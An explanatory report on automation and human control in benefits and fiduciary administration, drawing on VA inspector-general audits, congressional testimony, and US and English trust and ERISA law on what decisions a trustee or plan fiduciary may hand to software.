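# Automation and human control in fiduciary and benefits administration

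## What is fiduciary and benefits administration, and where does human judgment enter?

Benefits administration is the work of deciding claims, calculating and paying benefits, notifying claimants and handling appeals. Pension funds, insurers, private trustees and government agencies all do it, and much of the money goes to people who are old, disabled, bereaved or poor. Some administrators are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to act with loyalty and care for someone else's benefit. Software has long done the arithmetic, and in some benefit programs it now does everything from reading the application to sending the money without an employee opening the file.

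Whether someone ought to open it depends on what the payer owes the claimant and on how much judgment the claim calls for.

### Who owes what to whom

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Managing Someone Else's Money*, a guide for relatives and friends, defines a fiduciary as anyone appointed to manage money or property for someone else. It lists four duties: acting only in that person's interest, managing the money carefully, keeping it separate from the fiduciary's own, and keeping records. Lawyers call the first duty loyalty and the second prudence. A fiduciary with more than one beneficiary also has a duty of impartiality.

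The private trustee is the classic case. Under the Utah Code's *Duties and Power of Trustee* (2025), a trustee must administer the trust solely in the interests of the beneficiaries. If she sells trust property to herself, a beneficiary can usually void the sale, and the law presumes a conflict of interest when the buyer is her husband, her brother or her lawyer. She must use reasonable care, skill and caution, and give due regard to each beneficiary's interests, which need not mean equal shares. For example, a widow who lives on the trust's income may want different investments from the children who will inherit the capital. Many trusts let the trustee decide how much to pay and when. Even if the trust document calls that discretion "absolute" or "uncontrolled", a Utah trustee must use it in good faith and in line with the trust's purposes.

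In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private-sector pension and health plans. The U.S. Code's section on *Fiduciary duties* (2010) requires a plan fiduciary to act solely in the interest of participants and beneficiaries, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying the plan's reasonable expenses. ERISA assigns these duties according to what a person does. A plan employee who handles claims is not a fiduciary if he has no discretion over the plan, no control of its assets and no role in investment advice.

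As public agencies, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Social Security Administration owe claimants what statutes and regulations require, along with due process, which at its core means notice of a decision and a fair chance to contest it. They are not usually fiduciaries in the strict sense. Even people called trustees may not be fiduciaries. Medicare's medical insurance fund has a Board of Trustees, but under the law set out in the Social Security Administration's *Federal Supplementary Medical Insurance Trust Fund*, a member of that board "shall not be considered to be a fiduciary".

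A person appointed to manage a vulnerable beneficiary's money has strict fiduciary duties. Social Security calls this person a representative payee, and VA calls them a fiduciary. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains that the appointment covers only the benefit checks of the agency that made it. Even a daughter who already holds her father's power of attorney needs a separate appointment before she can handle his federal benefits.

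### The VA Fiduciary Program

VA's program for such appointments served more than 104,000 beneficiaries in fiscal 2023, who received over $2.7 billion, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's review *Lapse in Fiduciary Program Oversight Puts Some Vulnerable Beneficiaries at Risk* (2025). VA's Pension and Fiduciary Service runs the program and also administers benefits for survivors.

VA presumes that people can manage their own money. Staff need clear and convincing medical evidence to find otherwise. They then send the beneficiary a proposed finding of incompetency, and the beneficiary has 60 days to send evidence or ask for a hearing. Staff make the final decision after day 65. The 60-day period does not apply if a court has already declared the person incompetent.

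After that, VA appoints a fiduciary, generally a relative or friend. Very little of the work involved can be reduced to a formula. Field examiners judge whether the candidate is fit to serve and check on the beneficiary's welfare, other staff review the fiduciary's accounts, and a team at each regional office investigates credible allegations of misuse.

Oversight of beneficiaries also depends on routine steps, some of which have failed. VA's case system normally opens an oversight record automatically once staff finalize a finding of incompetency, but an employee has to create the record by hand when a court makes the finding. The VA Office of Inspector General found 311 beneficiaries with no record, which meant examiners could not visit them. These beneficiaries had received about $24.5 million without supervision. In 79 cases, the record had failed to migrate to a new computer system in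 2020. In the other 232, the inspectors found no sign that a record had ever existed.

Another review, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Failure to Flag Fiduciaries Who Were Removed Results in Risk to Vulnerable Beneficiaries* (2025), looked at 129 fiduciaries whom VA had removed. Staff had failed to flag 88 of them to prevent their reappointment. One of the 88 had misused more than $100,000, some of it at casinos, while the beneficiary was in the hospital. Staff had made the difficult judgment to remove that fiduciary but missed the simple clerical step of adding the flag.

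### Ministerial and discretionary work

ERISA offers a usable way to separate the easy steps from the hard ones. The Department of Labor listed eleven administrative tasks in questions and answers from 1975, including applying eligibility rules, calculating benefits, keeping service records and processing claims. Someone who does only these tasks, within rules and interpretations made by other people, is not a fiduciary. The department calls this work ministerial. It applies a fixed rule, whereas a discretionary decision requires judgment between permissible outcomes.

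The department illustrates the difference with two employees who share the title "benefit supervisor". The first computes each member's benefit from the plan's formula and passes the result to the plan administrator, who authorizes payment. He is not a fiduciary. The second is a fiduciary because she has the final say on payment in disputes over what the plan's eligibility provisions mean. A federal appeals court relied on the same distinction in 2012 in *Tocker v. Kraft Foods North America, Inc. Retirement Plan*, where it described an employee as a middle-level manager without discretionary power.

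Discretion also affects how a court reviews a denial of benefits when a claimant sues. Under the Supreme Court's rule in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), cited in an appeals opinion on Justia, the court reviews the denial afresh unless the plan gives the fiduciary discretionary authority to decide eligibility or interpret the plan's terms.

For software, the important words in the 1975 guidance are the ones about rules that other people have made. A program that applies a plan's formula does the calculating supervisor's job. But plan documents have gaps, and a person who fills a gap when writing the program has interpreted the plan for every member whose case falls into it. The judgment hasn't gone away. It has moved from the claims desk to whoever wrote the rule, and it now happens once instead of case by case. (How far the law lets a fiduciary delegate more than calculation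 is a separate question.)

### One claim, step by step

A survivor's claim to VA for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation involves both kinds of work. This benefit is a monthly tax-free payment to the spouse, children or parents of a service member who died in the line of duty, or of a veteran whose death VA attributes to an injury or illness from service (a "service-connected" death). VA began automating these claims in May 2020. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes the automated and manual processes side by side.

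**Intake.** When the survivor applies, software scans the application and the death certificate, extracts the data and tests the claim against predetermined rules. These steps are ministerial. If the claim fails a rule at any stage, it goes to staff in Philadelphia.

**Evidence.** In the manual process, claims processors review the file and gather what is missing. Requesting a form is routine, but deciding whether the file has enough evidence to rule on the claim takes judgment.

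A survivor can qualify for the benefit in four main ways: the veteran died of a service-connected disability, died of a condition that the law presumes to come from service and met the criteria for that presumption, had a 100 percent service-connected disability rating at death, or died because of VA medical treatment. Reading a rating off a record is ministerial, but deciding whether an old service injury contributed to a fatal illness can be discretionary, especially when the medical evidence conflicts. The survivor wins if the evidence on each side is equally persuasive, but someone has to judge whether it is.

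**Amount.** Staff or software set the benefit's start date, the monthly rate and any additions, such as the extra payment to a surviving spouse who needs a caregiver. Once the facts are settled, this step is a calculation.

By law, the decision notice must identify the issues decided, summarize the evidence and the law, list findings in the claimant's favor, identify any requirement the claimant did not meet, explain how to get the evidence and, where relevant, state what it would take to qualify. A template can supply most of this, but it can't easily supply the reason one doctor's opinion outweighed another's. The inspectors note that VA's automation cannot detect when a case needs a fuller explanation.

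**Payment** is ministerial. As a safeguard, the manual process bars the employee who implements a decision from also authorizing it, but in the automated process the same system does both.

On appeal, someone reviews the claim again, and the review is largely discretionary. Findings in the claimant's favor bind later decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error, so a notice that omits those findings can hurt a survivor years later.

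When a claim meets every rule, VA's system can process it end to end, from intake to notice and payment, with no human involvement.

### Kinds of automation and what each gets wrong

VA's system is rules-based software that applies conditions people wrote in advance. It can misread a document, or a rule may be wrong, incomplete or out of date, and the same mistake then recurs in every case that fits, even if nobody misjudges an individual case. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that about 2,000 of 12,500 automated burial benefit claims led to underpayments totaling $1.9 million, or roughly $950 a claim, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The title of the office's report, *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed*, indicates that the cause was late software updates.

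A predictive model uses patterns in past cases to estimate something, such as the chance that a claim is fraudulent. Its estimates can be right on average but wrong about a particular person. If past decisions were skewed, the estimates will tend to be skewed the same way.

A language model produces text, such as a summary of a medical file or a draft letter. That text can leave out the one page that mattered or state something the file does not support, and still read as well as an accurate version.

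An agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that also takes actions such as changing a record or releasing a payment. It inherits the language model's mistakes and can act on them before anyone reads the text. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The separation is useful for older software too, because a system's sophistication doesn't determine how much happens without a person. VA's rules-based system, for example, executes payments, though no one has reported that it contains a language model.

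The benefits consultancy Segal argues in *The Collaboration Revolution* (2025) that current tools cannot fully automate benefit plans, because each plan has its own rules, the data are messy and a wrong figure can derail someone's retirement. Segal may have an interest in this conclusion, since it sells advice to such plans. VA has for years granted some claims automatically from start to finish, but it has one national rulebook for this benefit and sends claims that don't fit to its staff, which is roughly what Segal's argument would predict.

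### In, on and over the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must act before each decision takes effect, as when Segal's pension analyst checks a machine-drafted calculation before making it final. A human is on the loop when a person monitors a running system and steps in on exceptions. For example, a supervisor might watch a payment run and stop the items that set off an alarm. A human is over the loop when people set the rules and review results in aggregate, not case by case.

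People are over the loop for the survivors' claims that VA's system grants by itself, because Pension and Fiduciary Service staff wrote the rules and carry out quality reviews afterwards. Employees decide the claims that the system could not grant, but no one is in the loop for the claims that it did grant. These labels describe only a person's position in the process, so even a reviewer who approves every file without reading it is in the loop.

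### Wrongful grants and wrongful refusals

An administrator can err by paying someone who is not entitled to the money or by refusing someone who is. Overpaying and underpaying are partial versions of these two errors.

A wrongful refusal harms the claimant at once. A widow denied a benefit has to cover the rent without it during any appeal, though she at least gets a letter telling her of the decision. A wrongful grant can continue for years because the recipient has no reason to complain. Task & Purpose (2026) describes a claim over a veteran's death from heart disease in 2023, in which VA's system wrongly approved $22,692 within two days. The public pays for such a mistake first, but CCK Law, a veterans law firm, warns that survivors could have to return the money. In a trust or pension fund, overpaying one beneficiary can also leave less for the others, which makes it a problem of impartiality.

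For someone with few savings, a wrongful refusal is usually the worse error, and VA's system accounts for this by either granting a claim or passing it to a person. But the system can still grant too little, and a survivor who receives a check and an approval letter may never suspect that the amount is wrong. The burial underpayments came from automated grants, as did some survivors' awards that lacked the caregiver addition.

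Finding either kind of error takes a person's time, and saving time was a large part of why VA automated. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that processing time for Survivors Pension claims, a separate benefit, fell from 173 days to 73 after January 2025, which VA attributes to both resourcing and automated tools. Requiring a person to check every claim would add back some of that time. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that at least 190 of about 8,100 automated grants in a year led to improper payments, meaning payments in the wrong amount, to the wrong person or without legal basis. Nearly all of the 8,100 had some defect of notice or procedure, but these mostly didn't affect the money. On the minimum estimate, a reviewer would have to read about 43 files to find one improper payment. Reading fewer files would be quicker, but someone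 would have to choose which ones to read without knowing where the errors are.

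## What does automation gain over human processing?

Administrators automate mainly to save time. Software can start processing a claim as soon as it arrives, even during a surge, while an employee must first finish the files ahead of it. Administrators also hope to treat claimants more evenly and to leave employees more time for difficult claims.

### The case for automating

Delay harms applicants even when the decision is eventually right. VA pays Survivors Pension only to people with limited income and net worth, so most of those who qualify have little to live on while they wait and may suffer losses, such as eviction, that back pay can't fully repair.

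Slow processing also costs the payer money. The VA Office of Inspector General's *VBA Overpaid Veterans Due to Delays in Reducing Compensation Benefits* (2021) estimated that about 45,300 of 51,700 benefit reductions (88 percent) were late, which led VA to overpay veterans.

A rule in software also gives two people with the same facts the same answer, whichever office handles the claim. Employees who rely on their own office's habits can't guarantee this consistency, which for a trustee comes close to the duty of impartiality. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) describes visits to three regional offices where staff used templates created by their own offices to notify veterans of proposed cuts. None of the letter systems the inspectors saw had standard wording for two common kinds of case.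 Some letters gave the wrong reason for the cut, and others left out the veteran's right to a hearing.

Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress in April 2026 that automating routine tasks let employees "focus on the decisions that require human judgment", MeriTalk reported. Routine tasks take up most of the time a claim is pending. Paul Shute, formerly VA's director of benefits automation, told The War Horse, a news site on military affairs, that about 86 percent of that time went into gathering evidence, making sense of it and getting a decision to the veteran, while deciding the claim was one of the quickest parts.

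If Shute is right, an agency can get much of the speed of automation while a person still makes the decision. VA's Automated Decision Support, a tool for disability claims, works roughly this way. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) describes how the tool retrieves records and checks them against the conditions for a benefit. For a Navy veteran, for example, it can check the dates of service and whether the veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. The employee sees which conditions the claim meets, can look for anything missing, and then decides.

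Devlin assured lawmakers that VA's automated tool for disability claims makes no decisions and will not deny a claim. VA's separate system for survivors' claims, however, grants some of them by itself.

### The measured gains

VA officials gave Congress most of the available figures at two hearings in April 2026. Devlin spoke at one, and Tim Sirhal, another senior benefits official, gave written testimony for the other (Sirhal, 2026, *Statement of Mr. Tim Sirhal*).

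| Measure | January 2025 | Spring 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days per disability claim | 141 | 81 | Government Executive |
| Average days per Survivors Pension claim | 173 | 73 | GovCIO Media |
| Average days per Veterans Pension claim | about 170 | about 57 | Sirhal |
| Pending claims for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation | 29,299 | 9,349 | GovCIO Media |

(Sirhal gives the improvements in days, so the starting figure for Veterans Pension is arithmetic. His numbers put the old Survivors Pension wait at 172 days, one fewer than Devlin's.)

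The changes are large, with almost 20,000 fewer Dependency and Indemnity Compensation claims pending. VA also completed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal 2025, according to GovCIO Media. But all of these figures come from VA, which presented them to the committees that oversee it.

VA's life insurance program, VALife, has gone further with automation. Sirhal reports that software fully handles more than 90 percent of its applications, which take an average of 11 minutes to fill in. The program offers at most $40,000 of cover and accepts any veteran aged 80 or under with a service-connected disability, so employees have almost nothing to judge.

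Health insurers report even faster results. Medicaid, the US public health program for people with low incomes, often requires a doctor to get approval before providing a treatment, a step called prior authorization. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), by MACPAC, a commission that advises Congress, cites vendors' reports that automation made submitting requests up to ten times faster, with a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases. Both figures come from UnitedHealth Group, a large insurer. MACPAC also cites a case study in which generative AI cut the time to draft a request letter for orthopedic surgery from between one and two hours to ten minutes.

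The 29-second figure is a median approval time, so it leaves out every patient whom the plan refused. Some Medicaid plans let software approve requests but send possible refusals to a person. A plan could approve its easy requests in half a minute, keep everyone else waiting for a week, and still report the same figure. MACPAC found that federal and state officials have little information about how plans use automation or how it affects patients' access to care.

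Figures on the money automation has saved are harder to find. Neither Sirhal's testimony nor the press accounts of Devlin's include an estimate. On the cost side, the Trump administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would give the Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of VA that handles claims, $130 million for automation and AI, Government Executive reports.

### How much of this is due to automation?

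The survivors' figures are weak evidence for automation, mostly because of timing. VA's system for granting Dependency and Indemnity Compensation claims had been running for more than four years by January 2025, when 29,299 of those claims were pending. Something else must have changed after that, unless VA greatly expanded what the system could do. According to GovCIO Media, Devlin explained that VA reduced the inventory "by prioritizing resources".

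The pension figures have a similar problem, because Sirhal doesn't name automation as the cause of the shorter waits. He mentions better forms, better letters, online filing and general progress in "modernizing" the work. According to *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, from the membership organization Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW), VA also increased hiring and made overtime mandatory to reduce its disability backlog. More people working longer hours would cut waiting times even without new software. The overtime also fits poorly with the claim that automation has freed employees for harder cases.

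To separate these causes, VA could introduce a tool at some regional offices a few months before others, keep staffing steady, and compare similar claims. The testimony and press accounts contain no such comparison. Average processing times can also mislead if they count only completed claims, because an agency can lower them by finishing many simple claims quickly while difficult ones remain pending.

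Hours saved also don't measure accuracy. Devlin told lawmakers that accuracy had reached about 94 percent, the highest in two years, and credited AI-assisted tools. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that this was the rate per issue, and that only 83.31 percent of whole claims were correct. Both figures can be right because one claim can cover several issues. If a veteran claims for a knee, a back and hearing loss, and VA gets each issue right 94 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right about 83 percent of the time.

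Sandra Flint, another VA official, defended the switch to measuring accuracy by issue, saying that it shows staff where the problems are, whereas under the claim-based measure one mistake makes the whole claim count as wrong. That is reasonable for training staff, but the lower, claim-based accuracy rate is more useful to a veteran wondering whether to check a decision.

Neither number shows whether the tools helped. Representative Maxine Dexter told the hearing that veterans' advocates in her district had the impression that errors were rising, though this was not a measured error rate. MACPAC cites a more worrying case from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. A Senate investigation found that one plan's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the plan was introducing automation. The timing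 doesn't prove that automation caused the rise, but the case shows that a faster process can coincide with many more refusals, which measures of speed would not detect.

### How often do people get it wrong?

Critics of automation sometimes compare it with a careful employee who has plenty of time. Audits of VA's manual work describe something quite different.

The 2026 review of adverse actions covered proposals to reduce or end a veteran's disability compensation. VA must send the veteran a letter explaining the proposal, allow 60 days for a response, and then make a final decision. From a random sample of cases closed in 2024, the VA Office of Inspector General estimated that staff made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases, or 34 percent. The errors led to improper payments in about 4,000 cases, totaling at least $16.9 million in underpayments and overpayments combined.

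Many of these mistakes had little to do with judgment. In one case, staff sent the final letter on November 5, 2024. Under the rule for that kind of case, the benefit cut takes effect on the first day of the month after 60 days have passed, so a spreadsheet could have calculated the correct date, February 1. The employee entered March 1, and VA overpaid the veteran by about $300.

Other errors cost far more. VA proposed to cut one veteran's rating for a heart condition from 100 percent to 10 percent because it believed its original decision was a clear mistake, but it wrote to the veteran that the condition had improved. A veteran who receives that letter would probably collect medical evidence and never challenge VA's claim of a mistake. VA made the cut without proper notice and so underpaid the veteran by about $26,600 over two years. In another case, an employee canceled the tracking entry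 for a proposed reduction for a veteran whose lung cancer had improved. Nobody made the final decision, and VA overpaid about $43,000 in 16 months.

An earlier audit by the VA Office of Inspector General found the same kinds of problems, estimating that staff had incorrectly processed 2,200 of 5,900 reductions from 2017 (38 percent). The two audits differ in scope, so the fall from 38 to 34 percent may not be an improvement. In March 2024, VA's quality staff warned regional offices about an "alarming number" of proposals closed without a final decision, but inspectors still found this error in cases from 2025.

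Error rates can be higher still when a decision requires more judgment. VA can pay a veteran at the 100 percent rate if service-connected disabilities prevent steady work, even when the formal rating is lower. Air Force Times (2024) reports that, over about a year, inspectors found at least one processing error in an estimated 74 percent of the claims VA granted on this basis and 76 percent of those it denied. A processing error doesn't always mean a wrong outcome, but underpayments came to about $84.7 million and overpayments to $9.8 million.

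At least 2 percent of VA's automated survivors' grants led to improper payments, against about 15 percent of the manual reductions. But nearly all of the automated grants had some flaw in notice or procedure, so their overall defect rate was much higher. Neither comparison is fair, because the software handles only claims that meet every rule, and cutting a benefit involves steps that granting one does not. For a proper test, VA would have to give employees a random share of the claims that its software could have granted, then audit both groups in the same way.

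For the reductions, the inspectors recommended standard letters and an automated report of proposals that still lack a final decision, along with an extra human review of certain final decisions. VA agreed to all of these recommendations.

But automation can take years to arrive after an agency agrees to it. VA began moving its letters into its main claims system in 2023 and tentatively planned to finish in late 2026 to early 2027. At the time of the review, it had not deployed the letters for these cases, and employees were still writing their own.

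### Could software flag a removed fiduciary?

Flagging removed fiduciaries is probably the clearest example of a task that people should not have to remember. Federal regulations bar anyone who has misused a beneficiary's VA money from serving as a fiduciary again, and VA's manual requires staff to mark such a person "Do Not Appoint" in the case system. Once staff have found misuse, they have nothing further to decide. Yet staff missed the flag in 68 percent of the cases in the VA Office of Inspector General's *Failure to Flag Fiduciaries Who Were Removed* (2025). One fiduciary, who had spent a beneficiary's money at casinos, went unflagged for more than six months after removal, until inspectors raised the case.

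Staff were more confused than careless. The manual didn't specify who should add the flag or when. Inspectors interviewed ten field examiners and ten service representatives, and most thought adding the flag was someone else's job. One member of a quality review team believed, wrongly, that the flag applied only to organizations. The quality checklists had no question about the flag, so reviewers weren't checking for it.

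With an automatic block, the system would set the flag as soon as an employee recorded that VA had removed a fiduciary for cause, and a person could lift it only by giving a written reason. The block would therefore protect the beneficiary by default, even if everyone forgot about the case.

The audit's figures allow a rough estimate of the gain. Of the 129 fiduciaries, 125 should have had a flag. Staff handled 41 cases correctly, flagging 37 of those 125 and none of the other four. A crude rule that flagged all 129 would have been right in 125 cases.

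Real software would do somewhat worse than that. The inspectors searched 817 records for keywords, rather than drawing a random sample, and then read the files. A program would have to rely on whatever removal reason an employee had entered, and those reasons were sometimes wrong. In 21 of the unflagged cases, staff had recorded misuse although no one ultimately found any, but these fiduciaries had knowingly broken VA's rules, which is also grounds for barring them. VA can also accept some people with a high-risk background check if there are mitigating circumstances, which a person has to weigh.

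Even so, the system does much less harm by wrongly blocking a suitable niece than by failing to block a thief. The niece can ask an employee to look again, but another beneficiary may lose their savings to the thief before anyone notices.

The inspectors recommended a clearer manual, training and a check for the flag in quality reviews, and VA agreed. They did not ask for an automatic block. VA's manual now tells staff to add the flag when they find misuse, so the flag still depends on someone remembering to add it.

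### Do staff investigate when they should?

Finding misuse is harder to automate, and it is also where one would most hope that human attention protects people. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Fiduciary Program's Misuse Allegation Process* (2026) examined about 1,600 allegations, completed between April 2024 and March 2025, that fiduciaries had misused a beneficiary's money. Staff closed an estimated 960 of them without an investigation. According to the inspectors, they should have investigated about 240 of those, or 25 percent.

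The estimate is rough because it rests on nine cases out of 36, and the inspectors' 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 40 percent. Even at the low end, VA failed to investigate well over 100 allegations in a year that it should have investigated. At least 110 of the 640 allegations that staff investigated ended in a finding of misuse. If the wrongly closed allegations involved misuse at the same rate, VA missed about 40 cases. The true number could be lower, since staff presumably investigated the more convincing allegations.

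In one of the closed cases, a daughter managed her parent's benefits. Staff asked her for financial statements in August 2024, but VA still hadn't received them when the parent died later that year. A field examiner noted potential misuse and recommended an investigation. Other staff closed the case because the daughter was the known heir and there was no evidence that she had spent the money improperly. But an investigation would have looked for that evidence, and being an heir gave her no right to misuse the money while her parent was alive.

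Many of these decisions stemmed from confusion between two standards of proof. VA's manual told staff to investigate unless there was "clear evidence that the allegation has no basis in fact". To conclude after an investigation that misuse had occurred, they needed a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more than 50 percent. Some staff demanded that level of proof before they would investigate at all, and the Pension and Fiduciary Service had encouraged this by sending two of its regional hubs checklists with the wrong standard. An employee who followed the checklist would make the same mistake on every file, much as a program with a bad rule would.

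Some failures in this process are clerical, and software could prevent them. Staff recorded the wrong date of receipt for about 22 percent of allegations, including one date that was 214 days late. A system could stamp the date when a complaint arrives and prevent staff from closing a case while the fiduciary still owes VA financial statements. It would be much less reliable at judging whether a daughter's explanation for a series of cash withdrawals is believable.

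VA rewrote the rule in May 2026. Staff no longer have to decide whether an allegation is "credible" before acting on it, and the manual now defines "clear evidence" and "no basis in fact". The new wording should remove some of the confusion, but an employee still has to read the file and decide whether the evidence meets those definitions.

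## What may a fiduciary hand over to a machine?

A fiduciary might not be allowed to let software judge whether a daughter's explanation for some cash withdrawals is believable, even if the software were capable of it. People who appoint a trustee rely on her judgment, and courts have long limited how much of it she can delegate. They developed those limits for agents such as lawyers, bankers and clerks, so applying them to software takes some care.

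### From personal duty to prudent delegation

Under the traditional rule, a trustee could delegate ministerial acts but had to make discretionary decisions herself, according to the Colorado Bar Association's *Wade/Parks Colorado Law of Wills, Trusts, and Fiduciary Administration*. She could send a clerk to collect the rent on a house, but she had to decide herself whether to sell it. American law was especially strict about investments. The second *Restatement of Trusts*, the American Law Institute's 1959 summary of trust law, barred trustees from letting anyone else select the trust's investments.

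This rule became outdated. It required even a retired schoolteacher who became trustee for her nephews to pick shares herself, though she probably shouldn't. In 1992 the Institute reversed its position on investments. Under section 80 of the third *Restatement*, a trustee must now do all her work personally except where a prudent person of comparable skill might delegate it.

Section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most US states have adopted in some version, follows the same approach. The West Virginia Legislature's *Delegation by trustee*, which enacts it, requires a trustee to use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing an agent, setting the scope and terms of the job, and periodically reviewing the agent's work. The agent owes the trust a duty to use reasonable care to comply with those terms. A trustee who meets these requirements is not liable for what the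 agent does, so beneficiaries who lose money have to seek compensation from the agent.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Delegation by trustee* keeps the old rule that a trustee has a duty not to delegate acts "involving the exercise of judgment and discretion", except those a prudent trustee could properly delegate.

English law is stricter about deciding who gets paid. Section 11 of the *Trustee Act 2000* lets trustees authorize "any person" to act as their agent, but trustees of a non-charitable trust cannot use this power to delegate decisions about whether or how to distribute the trust's assets. Nor can they delegate the choice of whether to charge a fee to income or capital, which could move a cost from a widow living on the income to the children who will inherit.

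A trust deed can override the English rule by giving trustees wider powers. Section 25 of the Trustee Act 1925 also lets an individual trustee delegate even her discretions by power of attorney for up to a year, though she remains liable for what her attorney does. Without one of these powers, an agent can process payments but can't choose who receives them, however competent the agent is. In most American states, a trustee could delegate that choice if doing so was prudent.

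### Is software a delegate or a tool?

A trustee who uses a spreadsheet to divide the trust's income has not delegated anything to it. A program that reads the file and picks the recipient looks more like an agent, because the trustee would otherwise have to give that work to a person.

But the delegation statutes assume an agent who can owe duties. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Delegation by Trustee*, for example, allows delegation "to any person", much as the English Act does. Software is not a legal person, so it has no money and a beneficiary can't sue it for carelessness.

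Whether the law treats a program as a trustee's tool or as her agent affects who pays for a mistake. Suppose a trustee's program sends one beneficiary $40,000 too much, he spends it, and the other beneficiaries sue. A court would probably treat the program as the trustee's tool and the payment as her own act. If the program were an agent, a trustee who had chosen and checked it carefully would owe nothing, and the beneficiaries would be left with a claim against the software, which a court is unlikely to accept.

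Unlike the program, the company behind it can be an agent. If the trustee hires an administrator that uses software to calculate and pay benefits, the administrator owes the trust a duty of care, and a careful trustee may escape liability. The position is less clear if a vendor only licenses the program and the trustee's own staff run it. The vendor could argue that it performed no function of the trust, and its contract may limit what it has to pay.

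A trustee who treats software as her tool still can't simply accept whatever it produces. In the English case *Turner v Turner* (1984), trustees signed documents distributing trust property because the man who set up the trust asked them to. They had not read the documents and did not realize that they had a choice. The court set the distributions aside because the trustees had never applied their minds to the decision.

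Those trustees had delegated nothing and had personally signed each document. A trustee who clicks "approve" on every recommendation from a program without considering any of them is in much the same position. She might meet every requirement for choosing and monitoring software and still have failed to make the decision.

### A death benefit and two relatives

The terms of the plan determine whether a person has to make a decision at all. In *Kennedy v. Plan Administrator for DuPont Savings and Investment Plan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2009, a man named his wife as the beneficiary of his savings plan. She gave up her claim to the money when they divorced, but he died without changing the beneficiary form. The plan paid her about $400,000 anyway, and his daughter sued on behalf of his estate.

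The Supreme Court sided with the plan because ERISA required the administrator to follow the plan documents, which gave the benefits to the person named on the form. The result was hard on the daughter, but the administrator had no judgment to make. Software could have found the form and correctly paid the ex-wife within seconds.

In many UK pension schemes, by contrast, the trustees choose who receives the lump sum when a member dies, and the member's form is only a guide to his wishes. Suppose the same man had belonged to one of these schemes, and his ex-wife had nursed him through his last illness. His daughter had not spoken to him for years, but she has a disabled child and little money.

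Software could find the form, confirm the death and the divorce, calculate the lump sum, ask both women for evidence, and warn the trustees that the form is older than the divorce. But the choice between the two women is a decision about how to distribute the trust's assets, so under section 11 the trustees can't give it to an agent unless the deed or some other power allows it.

The trustees would also be open to challenge if they tried to save time by adopting a rule, such as always following the form, and having software apply it. English trustees generally can't commit themselves in advance to using a discretion in a particular way, because they are supposed to consider the circumstances when the decision arises. An administrator can settle many eligibility questions by writing one rule, but that doesn't work where the trust calls for a fresh choice in each case.

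A recommendation is harder to assess. Suppose a model trained on the scheme's past decisions gives an 80 percent chance that trustees would choose the ex-wife. The figure shows how trustees treated families that looked similar in the data, which may help them to be consistent. But it barely reflects the nursing or the disabled child if nobody recorded such things in earlier cases.

If the trustees read both women's evidence, consider the score and choose the ex-wife, they have used their discretion. If they look only at the score, the daughter could rely on *Turner* to challenge the decision. She might never find out, though, because English trustees don't generally have to give reasons for such decisions. Even if she found out and won, the trustees would usually have to decide again, and could still choose the ex-wife.

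### What ERISA expects of whoever hires the software

ERISA also allows delegation within limits. The plan document must identify one or more "named fiduciaries", who are mainly responsible for running the plan. If the document sets out a procedure, they can divide most of their duties among themselves or designate other people to perform them. ERISA defines a "person" to include individuals, companies and several other kinds of organization, but not computer programs. An employer can therefore appoint an insurer to decide claims, and the insurer can use software, but the insurer remains the fiduciary for those decisions.

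The employer still has duties after it appoints the insurer. ERISA requires it to choose the insurer, and to decide whether to keep it, with the care that a prudent person familiar with such matters would use. In guidance from 1975, the Department of Labor told appointing fiduciaries to review the performance of their appointees at reasonable intervals.

The same guidance allows a fiduciary to rely on data and analysis from people who do ministerial work, provided she chose them prudently and has no reason to doubt their competence or integrity. The guidance predates modern claims software, but its test works well for software too. A fiduciary could rely on a program's pension calculations until she had reason to doubt them, such as a run of successful appeals on the same point. An employer that never asks how many appeals succeed would be unlikely to notice such a run.

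Pension regulators put similar duties on the people who hire administrators. Under the general code of practice that took effect in 2024, the UK's Pensions Regulator expects trustees to choose service providers carefully and monitor them, and holds trustees accountable for work they outsource. Those duties apply whether the administrator uses clerks or a language model to decide claims. Trustees therefore have reason to ask about changes to the administrator's software, especially if they affect who sees a member's case.

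The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority's August 2025 opinion deals with AI more directly, covering record-keeping, explanations and human oversight, but it concerns insurers, not pension funds. In the United States, the Department of Labor's 2021 cybersecurity tips advise plan fiduciaries to ask a provider about its security audits and past breaches. These are sensible questions for any software vendor, but they don't cover whether the system wrongly refuses claims.

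ERISA also requires a plan that refuses a claim to give its reasons in writing and offer a "full and fair review" by an appropriate named fiduciary. For health and disability claims, under the Department of Labor's regulation, whoever decides the appeal can't be the person who refused the claim or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the original decision. If the refusal involved medical judgment, the plan must also consult a suitably trained health professional.

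If a program refuses a claim and the plan runs the appeal through the same program, the claimant gets no fresh review, because the program would apply the same criteria to the same facts and refuse again. The plan could argue that the rule against reusing the decision-maker disqualifies nobody, since no individual made the first decision, but the lack of a fresh review makes this argument weak.

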